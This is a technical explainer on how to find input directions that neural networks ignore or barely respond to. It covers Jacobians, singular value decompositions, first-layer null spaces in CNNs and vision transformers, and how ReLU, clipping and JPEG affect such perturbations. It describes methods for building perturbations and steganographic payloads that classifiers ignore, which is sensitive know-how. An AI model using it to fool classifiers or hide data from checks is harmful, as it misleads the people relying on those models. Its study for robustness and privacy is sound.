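# Low-sensitivity directions in a neural network's input space: how to find them and what they are worth for robustness and privacy

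## What it means for a network to ignore a direction in its input

A trained neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a list of $m$ numbers, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Any change to the input has a size and a direction. The direction is a pattern across all $n$ numbers (brighten this pixel a little, darken that one twice as much) and usually involves more than one pixel. In some directions a tiny change to the input changes the output a lot, while in others a change big enough to make the image unrecognisable has no effect. Directions with little or no effect are called insensitive, inactive, null or harmless, among other names. Researchers have used them to attack networks, to harden them, to hide private data, and to decide where to add the noise that protects a person's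 record.

To say that a network "ignores" a direction is shorthand for that lack of effect and nothing more.

### Gains

The Jacobian, written $J$, is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one input $x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta.$$

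If the function is linear, $f(x)=Ax$, the Jacobian is $A$ itself at every input and the approximation is exact.

The singular value decomposition factors a matrix as $A=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are $n$ mutually perpendicular input directions, called singular vectors. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ lists the gain along each one, called its singular value, from largest to smallest. The columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions, which are also mutually perpendicular. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry as a matrix mapping a sphere of inputs to an ellipsoid, with the singular values as the stretching factors along the ellipsoid's axes.

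Take a linear map from three inputs to two outputs:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (x_1,x_2,x_3)\mapsto(3x_1,\;0.1x_2).$$

Its gains are 3, 0.1 and 0. A step of length one along the first axis changes the output by 3, along the second by 0.1, and along the third not at all. (The singular vectors here are simply the axes. In a real network each one mixes many inputs, but any matrix looks like this one after a rotation of its inputs and outputs, only with a longer list of gains.)

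That full list of gains is the sensitivity spectrum. The null space is the set of directions that the matrix sends exactly to zero, here the third axis. The row space is the set of directions perpendicular to the null space, here the plane of the first two axes, and the output depends only on the input's component in this space. The low-sensitivity subspace is the span of the singular vectors whose gains lie below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it is the plane of the second and third axes. It always contains the null space, but moving along its other directions still changes the output a little. For example, moving thirty units along the second axis changes the output by 3, as much as moving one unit along the first.

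A step in a random direction mixes all of these. Write $u$ for a random vector of length one and $u_i$ for its component along the $i$-th singular vector. The squared components add up to 1, and by symmetry each of them averages $1/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Au\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

For the three-gain map this is $(9+0.01+0)/3\approx 3$, a typical change of about 1.7, and nearly all of it comes from one direction. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for networks. Small Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ in each input produces an expected squared change of about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ and equals the sum of its squared gains. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ recovers the formula above. The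 proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) instead uses vectors of $n$ random signs, which have squared length $n$, so the division by $n$ disappears. Readers comparing "average sensitivity" across papers therefore have to check which convention each one uses.

The average sensitivity is a poor guide to the extremes, and a worse one as $n$ grows. Suppose a map has 784 inputs, one gain of 3 and 783 gains of zero. A random unit step has an expected squared effect of $9/784$, so the output typically changes by about 0.11, which is 28 times less than it changes for a unit step along the one direction that affects it. Someone who tested this map with random noise would wrongly conclude that it was mildly sensitive to every direction.

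### Why ignored directions must exist

A direction $v$ has no first-order effect at $x$ when $Jv=0$. This is a system of $m$ linear equations, one for each output, in $n$ unknowns. If $n$ exceeds $m$, the solutions have at least $n-m$ dimensions, whatever the network has learned. A classifier that takes the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit and returns ten scores therefore ignores, to first order, at least 774 dimensions at every input where it has a Jacobian. If its last step is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, the ten outputs have only nine degrees of freedom (Benfenati and Marta, 2021, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*), and the minimum rises to 775.

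Many networks are not quite smooth, because the common ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a kink in the function. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the input space divides into flat-sided tiles. The network is exactly affine (a linear map plus a constant) inside each tile, and the Jacobian fails to exist only on the boundaries, which have zero volume. The count therefore holds at almost every input.

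Training can make a network ignore many more directions than this minimum. Walker and colleagues prove that if the training data are sparse in their technical sense, and the sizes of the Jacobian and the constant term are capped, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a Jacobian of rank one at each training point. Such a classifier responds to a single direction there and ignores the other 783. In their experiments, image classifiers came closer to having a rank-one Jacobian as their capacity grew, and moved further from it with more data augmentation.

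The number of ignored dimensions also depends on what we count as the output. If we count only one of the ten scores, then $m=1$ and the map ignores at least 783 dimensions. A map with at least as many outputs as inputs can ignore none.

### Three meanings of "ignored"

The counting argument applies to one input at a time. It does not show that the network ignores the same directions at different inputs, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from conflating the two claims.

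The strictest meaning is that a direction has no effect at any input, for a step of any length. Work on the idea began near this end. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, examined the null space of each layer's weight matrix, hoping to flag inputs unlike the training data. They pointed out that a single layer with $K$ inputs and $M$ outputs, $K>M$, leaves $K-M$ dimensions along which anyone can add as much as they like to a sample. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, moved from single layers to the whole map and defined its null space as

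$$N(f)=\{v : f(x+av)=f(x)\ \text{for every input } x \text{ and every number } a\}.$$

$N(f)$ is a subspace. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ both belong to it, a step along $v_1$ changes nothing, and neither does a further step along $v_2$, so their sum also belongs. The condition must hold for every number $a$. For example, $\cos x$ repeats after a step of $2\pi$ from any point, but not after a step of $\pi$, so its null space contains only zero. For an ordinary fully connected network, the null space of the first weight matrix always lies inside $N(f)$, because whatever that matrix sends to zero never reaches the later layers. Li and Short's digit classifier has 784 inputs and a first layer of 32 units, so the null space of its first weight matrix has 752 dimensions.

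A weaker meaning is that a direction has no first-order effect at one input, $Jv=0$ at $x$. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, call the set of these directions the local null space. Bradshaw (2026) explains in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* that a step of length $t$ along one of them still changes a smooth network's output by an amount of order $t^2$. A ReLU network's output doesn't change at all until the step leaves the linear region containing $x$, and beyond that region the Jacobian at $x$ no longer determines how the output changes.

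The last meaning uses the level set through $x$ instead of straight lines. This set contains every input $x'$ with $f(x')=f(x)$, however far it is from $x$.

A small bend in the three-gain map pulls the meanings apart. Add $\tfrac12x_3^2$ to the second output:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\left(3x_1,\;0.1x_2+\tfrac12x_3^2\right).$$

At the origin the Jacobian is still $A$, with gains 3, 0.1 and 0, so the third axis is ignored to first order. A step of 0.1 along it changes the output by 0.005, but a step of 1 changes it by 0.5, which is five times the effect of the same step along the second axis, even though the second axis has the higher gain at the origin. To hold the output fixed while moving along the third axis, one has to move along the second as well, following the parabola $x_1=0$, $x_2=-5x_3^2$, which is the level set through the origin. At the point $(0,-5,1)$ on this parabola, the ignored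 direction is $(0,-10,1)$, which is close to the second axis. No nonzero direction is ignored at every point, so $N(f)$ contains only the zero vector. Benfenati and Marta work through a two-input case whose level sets are also parabolas, and explain that in general the null direction turns because the Jacobian changes from point to point.

A curve inside a level set always runs in a direction that lies in the local null space of the Jacobian, because the output is constant along the curve and its derivative in that direction is therefore zero. With $m$ outputs and a Jacobian of full rank $m$, the level set has $n-m$ dimensions. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, use this argument for a single output, the confidence in one class. The level set then has $n-1$ dimensions wherever the gradient is not zero, and the gradient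 is perpendicular to it. By taking small steps perpendicular to the gradient, with a correction after each, they moved from a photograph of a goose to an image that a person would call a Scottish terrier, while a standard image classifier still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

Several of these papers do not keep the meanings separate. Bradshaw distinguishes "ignored everywhere" from "ignored at this input" more sharply than the others, yet his introduction states that for a ReLU network the two coincide and both equal the null space of the first weight matrix. His Proposition 3 implies otherwise. In Li and Short's classifier, that null space has 752 dimensions, but the level set through an input inside a tile has at least 774. The 22 or more extra dimensions come from the later layers, which reduce 32 numbers to ten.

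*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in its abstract perturbations that leave the output unchanged "regardless of their magnitudes". This is true of perturbations in the null space of a linear first layer, but a lemma in the same paper shows that it is not true of the extra perturbations that a ReLU layer hides. If a ReLU unit's input is −2, that input can fall by any amount without changing the unit's output, but it can rise by at most 2. Which units have this slack depends on the network's input.

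Cook and colleagues make a different error when they extend their argument to deeper layers. They claim that if the early layers map an input $z$ into the null space of a later weight matrix, then adding $z$ to any input has no effect. The argument holds only for the first layer, because a nonlinear layer's output for a sum need not equal the sum of its outputs for each term. For example, if $f(x)=\max(0,-x)$, then $f(1)=0$, so by their reasoning adding 1 to any input should change nothing, but $f(-1)=1$ and $f(-1+1)=0$.

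### The part a network uses and the part it ignores

Given a null space, any input splits in exactly one way into a part inside it and a part perpendicular to it:

$$x=x_{\text{used}}+x_{\text{ignored}},\qquad x_{\text{ignored}}=BB^\top x,$$

where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space. For the linear three-gain map, the input $(2,5,7)$ splits into $(2,5,0)$ and $(0,0,7)$. The output is $(6,\,0.5)$, and it stays $(6,\,0.5)$ if someone replaces the 7 with any other number. With the whole-map null space $N(f)$ the same swap is exact for every input, and Li and Short use it to join the used part of one picture to the ignored part of another.

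With a Jacobian $J$, the split applies to a small change $\delta$ in the input, not to the input $x$ itself. $J$ passes on one part of $\delta$ and ignores the other. Deleting the "ignored" part of $x$ would be a large change, and could move the input far outside the region where $J$ describes the network. Chen and colleagues call the part of a perturbation that is passed on harmful and the ignored part harmless. Two perturbations with the same harmful part have the same effect on a linear layer, even if one is much longer.

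The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. In the linear example, a step of 1,000 along the third axis does nothing, but a step of just over 0.1 along the first axis can change a decision that depends on whether the first output exceeds some cut-off, if that output is 0.3 below the cut-off. Chen and colleagues compared large and small perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by measuring the root mean squared change in a network's outputs. At the smallest perturbation size they tested, an adversarial perturbation (a small change chosen to make the answer wrong) moved the outputs by 6.2, and Gaussian noise moved them by 0.12. A perturbation from the null space, at 32 times that size, moved them by less than $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. What the paper calls the least harmful perturbation moved the outputs by 0.0003 at the smallest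 size and 0.0105 at 32 times the size. This growth is roughly proportional to the perturbation's length, as expected for a gain that is tiny but not zero.

Finding these directions normally requires white-box access, meaning full access to a model's weights and gradients. The weights give the first layer's null space, and the gradients give the Jacobian. Bradshaw trained a small network to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, then looked for rotations of one molecule that left the prediction unchanged. Using gradients, he found such rotations at 45° and 189°, which changed the prediction by no more than $10^{-10}$ electronvolts. The best of 10,000 random rotations changed it by 0.19 electronvolts. Someone who can only submit inputs and read numerical outputs can estimate the Jacobian by slightly changing each input coordinate in turn, but this takes $n+1$ queries for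 every point examined, or 785 for one small image of a handwritten digit.

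## Reading ignored directions off the first layer's weights

The first layer of most networks multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$. Anyone who has those weights can compute exactly which directions the layer ignores, and the answer holds for every input and for steps of any length. To see why, write the network as $f(x)=g(Wx+b)$, where $g$ stands for everything after the first layer. If $Wv=0$, then for any number $a$

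$$f(x+av)=g(Wx+aWv+b)=g(Wx+b)=f(x).$$

The argument fails if the network has a shortcut that carries the input around the layer. Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to deeper layers, and had to remove the shortcuts around them first.

The procedure is short:

1. Write the layer as a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, one for each output, and $n$ columns, one for each input.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, with all $n$ columns of $V$.
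3. Keep the columns of $V$ whose singular value is zero, or at most some threshold $\tau$. Call the matrix of the $k$ kept columns $B$.
4. Pick any $k$ numbers $z$ and add $\delta=Bz$ to the input.
5. Run the network on $x$ and on $x+\delta$ and compare the output numbers. (Comparing only the predicted class would hide small changes.)

Step 2 can miss the null space if it uses the economy version of the decomposition, which most numerical software offers. This version returns only as many columns of $V$ as the smaller dimension of $W$. When $W$ has fewer rows than columns and its rows are linearly independent, the omitted columns form a basis for the null space.

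A fully connected layer can be decomposed directly because its weights are already stored as a matrix. The 752 ignored dimensions of Li and Short's digit classifier come from this decomposition. Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that the ignored subspace of a linear layer has dimension $n-\operatorname{rank}(W)$. When $n>m$, the rows of a trained weight matrix are usually linearly independent, so the dimension is $n-m$. If $n\le m$ and the columns are linearly independent, the layer has no ignored directions.

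In that last case Chen and colleagues use the unit vector $\delta$ that minimises $\|W\delta\|$, which they call the least harmful perturbation. They derive it as the eigenvector of $W^\top W$ with the smallest eigenvalue. Since $W^\top W=V\Sigma^2V^\top$ when $W$ has at least as many rows as columns, this eigenvector is the last column of $V$, and a unit step along it changes the layer's output by the smallest singular value.

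Li and Short prove that the whole-map null space $N(f)$ is always the null space of some linear first step, but that step need not be the network's first layer as designed. Suppose a linear layer from 784 to 1,000 dimensions feeds into one from 1,000 to 10, with no nonlinearity in between. The first matrix generally has no null space, but the product of the two matrices has a null space of at least 774 dimensions. Multiplying consecutive linear layers together before taking the decomposition can therefore reveal ignored directions that the first matrix alone would miss.

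### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it outputs the weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel. The matrix for this operation has one row for each kernel at each position, with the kernel's weights in the columns of the pixels it covers and zeros elsewhere. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 5×5 image at nine positions, so the matrix is 9 by 25.

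For a single kernel on a one-channel image, Li and Short prove that the matrix has full rank for all but a negligible set of kernels. A 3×3 kernel on a 28×28 image produces 26×26 outputs, which leaves $784-676=108$ ignored dimensions. If the border is padded with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input, there are usually no ignored dimensions.

Real layers have many kernels, and a change must then escape all of them at once. Let $C_{\text{in}}$ be the number of input channels (three for a colour image), $C_{\text{out}}$ the number of kernels and $s$ the stride, which is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. Apart from effects at the border, an image of $H$ by $L$ pixels supplies $C_{\text{in}}HL$ numbers, and the layer returns $C_{\text{out}}HL/s^2$. There are more inputs than outputs only if

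$$C_{\text{out}}<C_{\text{in}}\,s^2 .$$

For colour images, the limit is 3 kernels at stride 1, 12 at stride 2 and 48 at stride 4. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of kernels in several standard networks, the null space disappeared at these values.

Computing the rank is still necessary, because counting inputs and outputs can give the wrong dimension for the null space. A corollary in the same paper gives the dimension as inputs minus outputs, or zero if that is negative, provided that the kernels are linearly independent and at least as wide as the stride, but those conditions are too weak. For example, suppose a layer applies two 2×2 kernels at stride 1 to a one-channel image, and one kernel subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it while the other subtracts the neighbour below. The kernels are linearly independent and the layer has nearly twice as many outputs as inputs,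 so the corollary gives a dimension of zero. But adding the same brightness to every pixel changes neither set of differences, so the null space has at least one dimension.

### The count for ResNet-50

The first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier, has 64 kernels of 7×7 pixels in three colour channels, applied with stride 2. This layer can be written as either of two matrices, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether it ignores any input directions.

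At one position, the patch matrix maps the $7\times7\times3=147$ numbers under the kernels to 64 outputs, so at least 83 directions in the patch have no effect on those outputs.

The whole-image matrix maps the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image to the layer's $112\times112\times64=802{,}816$ outputs. A direction in its null space has to satisfy more than five equations for every unknown, and for generic weights only the zero vector does. The 83 free directions of a single patch disappear because the patches overlap. Away from the border, each pixel lies in 9 to 16 patches, and a change to it would have to leave the layer's output unchanged for all of them.

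An easy mistake in code is to unfold an image into 12,544 separate patches and add a null vector to each. The patches then have conflicting values for the pixels they share, so no image corresponds to them. Folding them back into an image adds up or averages these values, and the resulting changes to the patches generally lie outside the null space. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which uses low-gain directions to tie data to one model, acknowledges in an appendix that its first-layer bound carries over exactly from patches to images only where patches do not overlap.

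Chen and colleagues avoided the difficulty by changing the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the first layer of an unmodified ResNet-50 has 16,384 outputs, so it has no exact null space. They replaced that layer with two, the first of which has only 10 kernels and 2,560 outputs. This leaves $3{,}072-2{,}560=512$ ignored dimensions.

To choose a direction among the 512, they computed an adversarial perturbation, projected it onto the null space, and rescaled it so that the largest change to any pixel was 8/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then multiplied it by powers of two. The table gives the root mean square change in the network's outputs.

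| Change added to the image | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space change | 3.6×10⁻¹⁵ | 3.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8×10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2×10⁻¹⁵ | 5.4×10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Least harmful change | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 5.00 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 6.20 | 6.32 | 5.54 | 5.61 | 6.66 | 11.27 |

The size of the rounding error in the first row shows that the computation used 64-bit numbers. Networks more often run in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, where the same test would leave a much larger rounding error (around one part in ten million for 32 bits) even if the first layer ignored the direction exactly.

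The top row may make the experiment's result look stronger than it is. The exact invariance holds for a network with a bottleneck built into its first layer, which the standard ResNet-50 lacks. Also, at 32 times the starting size, the largest pixel change is 256/255, slightly more than the full range from black to white, so an ordinary image file cannot store the changed image, although a network can still process it as an array.

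### Patch projections in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and multiplies each one by the same matrix to produce a list of numbers called an embedding. This is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width, so the inequality above still applies, and a null space must exist if the embedding is shorter than the patch. The overlap problem does not arise because no pixel belongs to two patches. Each patch can therefore receive its own null vector, and the dimension of the null space for the whole image is the sum of the dimensions for the patches.

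In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null space of this matrix for several pretrained models. The last column of the table multiplies the dimension they found by the number of patches in a 224×224 image, which has 150,528 values.

| Model and patch size | Numbers per patch | Embedding length | Ignored dimensions per patch | Ignored dimensions per image |
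|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 112,896 |
| ViT-small, 16×16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 75,264 |
| ViT-small, 32×32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 131,712 |
| ViT-base, 32×32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 112,896 |
| ViT-large, 32×32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| ViT-base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 2 | 392 |
| ViT-large, 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Several of these unmodified models ignore most of the input space exactly. Whether a model does so depends on two design choices, patch size and embedding length, and has no obvious relation to how well it was trained.

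ViT-base with 16×16 patches, usually called ViT-B, is the borderline case. Its patch matrix is square, 768 by 768, so its shape doesn't guarantee any ignored directions. Liu and colleagues found two ignored dimensions, while Wang and colleagues report that the smallest singular value of a pretrained ViT-B's patch matrix is 0.0000368, which is not zero. The two groups may have used different copies of the model, but both results can also be right for the same copy, because the dimension of the null space depends partly on how small a singular value must be to count as zero. A common rule in numerical software treats a singular value as zero if it is below the product of the largest singular value, the longer side of the matrix, and the relative rounding error of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found a largest singular value of 9.57, which puts the cut-off near 0.0009 in 32-bit arithmetic,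 so the smallest singular value counts as zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the cut-off is around $10^{-12}$, and the same value counts as nonzero.

### Choosing the threshold

It is more useful to set the tolerance openly, by choosing the threshold $\tau$ of the low-sensitivity subspace, which Wang and colleagues call the $\tau$-insensitive subspace. The columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have length one, so a change $\delta=Bz$ has the same length as $z$, and

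$$\|W\delta\|\le\tau\|z\|=\tau\|\delta\| .$$

Directions that are only approximately ignored can still change the first layer's output. If the entries of $z$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared effect is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared singular values that were kept. This can be far below the bound if most of them are much smaller than $\tau$. If all $P$ patches of an image receive the same change, the bound on the whole first-layer output is $\sqrt P$ times the bound for one patch, or 14 times for ViT-B's 196 patches.

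The number of directions gained by raising $\tau$ depends on the singular value spectrum. For ViT-B, Wang and colleagues report a median singular value of 0.048 and a maximum of 9.57. A threshold of 0.05 therefore includes at least half of the 768 directions, and a unit step within their span changes the patch's embedding by at most 0.05. The top 107 directions account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. So hundreds of directions per patch have very little effect on the embedding, even though the model has almost no exact null space.

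The singular values of ResNet-50's patch matrix have a maximum of 3.82, a median of 0.59 and a minimum of $7.8\times10^{-8}$, and 33 directions account for 99% of the sum of their squares. These figures can only describe the 64 singular values that an economy decomposition returns, because the median would be zero if they included the 83 exact zeros. A threshold at the reported median would admit about 115 of the 147 directions in a patch, subject to the earlier caveat about overlap. The decompositions are fast, taking 1.8 milliseconds for ResNet-50 and 145 milliseconds for ViT-B on one graphics card.

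The value of $\tau$ means little on its own, because doubling the first layer's weights and halving whatever follows doubles every first-layer singular value without changing the function the network computes. The important quantity is how far the final output moves. Suppose the later layers stretch the difference between the first layer's outputs for the original and changed inputs by a factor of at most $L$. The final output then moves by at most $r=L\|W\delta\|$, and the gap between any two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. If the winning class leads by more than that, the prediction cannot change.

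$L$ is hard to know in advance, and multiplying the worst cases for each layer usually gives a number too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues instead measured the deviation directly at seven points in ResNet-50. At their default strength, it grew ninefold, from 0.011 at the first point to 0.102 at the sixth, then fell to 0.005 at the last, a drop that only measurement could have shown.

A practical method is to start with the directions that have the smallest singular values, add more until the measured output change reaches an acceptable limit, and then repeat the check on inputs that weren't used to choose the directions. A network with small patches has fewer directions to choose from. When Wang and colleagues altered the inputs of SwinV2-tiny, a transformer whose 4×4-pixel patches hold only 48 numbers each, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell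 by nine percentage points, compared with 0.1 for ResNet-50.

### What ReLU and pooling add

At a given input, a network can also ignore changes that lie outside the null space of its first matrix $A$. Chen and colleagues analyse the two-step network $f(x)=\sigma(Ax)$. If $\sigma$ is one-to-one, as sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are, the network ignores only changes in the null space of $A$. ReLU and pooling can send different values to the same value, so they may add more ignored changes, but only if some input change $\delta$ produces a hidden change $A\delta$ that $\sigma$ ignores.

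For example, a layer with two inputs and two ReLU units that receive $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ has an invertible weight matrix, so the matrix has no null space. At the input $(1,2)$, the units receive 3 and −1 and output 3 and 0. Adding $(a,-a)$ to the input leaves the first unit's input at 3 and changes the second's to $-1+2a$, so the output stays the same for any $a\le 0.5$. At the input $(2,1)$, the units receive 3 and 1. Both are active, so every small enough nonzero change affects the output.

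The ignored changes at $(1,2)$ form a half-line, not a subspace, so a singular value decomposition cannot find them. For a single ReLU layer, a change is ignored if it has no effect on the active units and does not push any inactive unit above zero. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities that standard optimisation software can solve, but they have to be solved again for each input.

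Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small region. If a region holds 5, 3, 1 and 0, the 3 can rise to 5 or fall by any amount without changing the output, and even the 5 can fall if another value rises to exactly 5. Average pooling is linear, so it ignores any changes that add up to zero within each region, whatever the values there. When it follows a ReLU, however, the input changes that produce such a pattern depend on which units are active. The published version of the paper also proves that the set of ignored input changes can only grow from one layer to the next. A null space computed from the first layer is therefore safe to use but may miss many of the changes that the whole network ignores.

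### From arrays to image files

All of this assumes that the network receives $x+\delta$ exactly as computed. Saving the changed input as an ordinary image file can alter it in several ways.

Clipping is often the worst problem. Image formats limit each pixel to a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and software clips values outside it. Suppose a layer adds two pixels, so that it ignores changes along $(1,-1)$. Starting from $(0.9,0.5)$, a step of 0.3 gives $(1.2,0.2)$, and the sum is still 1.4. Clipping turns this into $(1.0,0.2)$, and the sum drops to 1.2 because the part cut off was not in the null space. A null vector typically changes every pixel in a patch, so a single pixel that is already pure black or white can block any step one way along the vector.

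Li and Short leave room in the pixel range by reducing the contrast of the picture the network is meant to classify to a fifth. They train the classifier on faded copies as well, and it still recognises 99.78% of the faded training digits. In their privacy test, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for pixels outside the range, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. The requirement $0\le x+Bz\le1$ is a set of linear inequalities in $z$, so a solver can enforce it exactly, though this leaves smaller changes or fewer usable directions.

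Rounding does less damage but is harder to avoid. An 8-bit file stores each pixel as a multiple of 1/255, which introduces an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. The errors at different pixels are nearly independent, so they have about the same size along every singular vector, including the most sensitive. ViT-B's top direction has a gain of 9.57, so the error along it moves the embedding by about 0.01, or a few times more after the usual rescaling of pixel values. That would rarely change a prediction, but it is far larger than $10^{-15}$. Getting identical outputs therefore requires passing on the unrounded values.

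Lossy compression is more destructive. JPEG stores fine patterns coarsely or drops them, regardless of which patterns a particular network ignores. When Wang and colleagues re-encoded altered CIFAR-10 images at JPEG quality 75, the accuracy of the ViT-B they were made for fell from 98.7% to 68.4%. Random crops of 10% to 40% lowered it by only one to three points. That small drop is surprising if the images were cropped after they were altered, because a crop usually shifts the patch grid, and there is no reason to expect a vector in the null space of one grid position to be in the null space of another.

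Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels in the same way. If $R$ is the matrix that resizes the image, the condition for an ignored direction changes from $Wv=0$ to $WRv=0$. Wang and colleagues avoid this issue by adding their change after resizing, clipping and normalising the image, so the recipient must feed the altered numbers to the model without repeating those steps.

Someone who knows the resizing method can instead treat it as the first layer. Shrinking a colour photograph from 1,000×1,000 pixels to 224×224 reduces 3,000,000 numbers to 150,528. The usual interpolation methods are linear until the final rounding and clipping, so by the rank theorem, resizing ignores at least 2,849,472 dimensions. A ResNet-50 that generically ignores no direction at its own input size therefore ignores about 95% of the dimensions of the uploaded photograph.

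## Estimating low-sensitivity directions for a whole network from its Jacobian

Later layers can cancel a change that the first layer passes on. Finding the input directions where this happens requires the Jacobian of the whole network, which depends on the input. The Jacobian at a single input gives low-sensitivity directions that hold near that input, and Jacobians computed over a sample can be combined to find directions that many inputs share.

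### The Jacobian at one input

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, can compute the Jacobian in pieces. One backward pass returns a row of $J$, which holds the derivatives of a single output with respect to every input. One forward-mode pass returns the product $Jv$ for a chosen direction $v$, which is a column of $J$ if $v$ is a coordinate axis. Either pass takes a few times as much compute as running the network once. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten scores, the full Jacobian takes ten backward passes or 784 forward-mode passes. Dropout and any other random parts of the network must be off, or each row will belong to a slightly different function.

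Once the rows are in memory, there is no need to list the $n-m$ null vectors. Subtracting the projection of a proposed change $\delta$ onto the row space leaves only the part with no first-order effect:

$$\delta_{\text{ignored}}=\delta-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\delta .$$

The matrix to invert, $JJ^\top$, is only $m$ by $m$. If some outputs depend on others, as probabilities that sum to one do, $JJ^\top$ has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse of $J$ must replace $J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}$. Forming $JJ^\top$ also squares the gains, so in 32-bit arithmetic any gain below about 1/3,000 of the largest is lost to rounding error. Decomposing $J$ directly avoids this.

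Storing $J$ becomes a problem as the number of outputs grows. For 1,000 class scores and a 224×224 colour photograph, $J$ has 150 million entries and takes up 602 megabytes. Between two blocks of a language model, the input and output have the same length, so the Jacobian has as many rows as columns. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four language models. They did this for 768 combinations of text and position per model. The largest model has 5,120 numbers per position, so its Jacobians have 3.9 million rows in total.

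We can find the largest gain and its direction without computing the full matrix. We start with a random $v$, compute $u=Jv$ with a forward-mode pass and $J^\top u$ with a backward pass, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component along the $i$-th singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$, so the error shrinks to $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ times its previous size. A round adds about one correct decimal digit when the top two gains are 3 and 1, but a digit takes 34 rounds when they are 3 and 2.9.

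The smallest gain is much harder to find. The same iteration will find it if applied to $\sigma_1^2I-J^\top J$ instead of $J^\top J$, because this reverses the order of the gains. But for the linear map with gains 3, 0.1 and 0, the two smallest gains become 8.99 and 9, which are so close that each further digit of accuracy takes about 2,000 rounds. It is usually better to find the $k$ most sensitive directions and keep everything perpendicular to them. No unit step in that space has a first-order effect larger than $\sigma_{k+1}$. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) estimates the leading gains of image encoders by randomised range-finding, which multiplies $J$ by a batch of random vectors and decomposes a much smaller matrix built from the results.

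### Directions that many inputs share

Engineers with slow simulations and many parameters worked out the standard method for this case. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) gave it a theoretical foundation and credited an earlier thesis by Russi with a similar procedure. For a function $f$ with one output, Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, give these steps:

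1. Draw $N$ inputs at random from the distribution of interest.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each one.
3. Average the products of each gradient with itself, $\hat C=\frac1N\sum_j\nabla f_j\nabla f_j^\top$.
4. Take the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\hat C$.

Each eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative of $f$ along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the active subspace, and the rest span the inactive one. With several outputs, $J^\top J$ replaces $\nabla f\nabla f^\top$, as in the stacked Jacobians that Ha and colleagues use to shape privacy noise. For any unit vector $v$,

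$$v^\top Cv=\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 ,$$

and since a squared length is never negative, this is zero only if $Jv=0$ at practically every input that the distribution produces.

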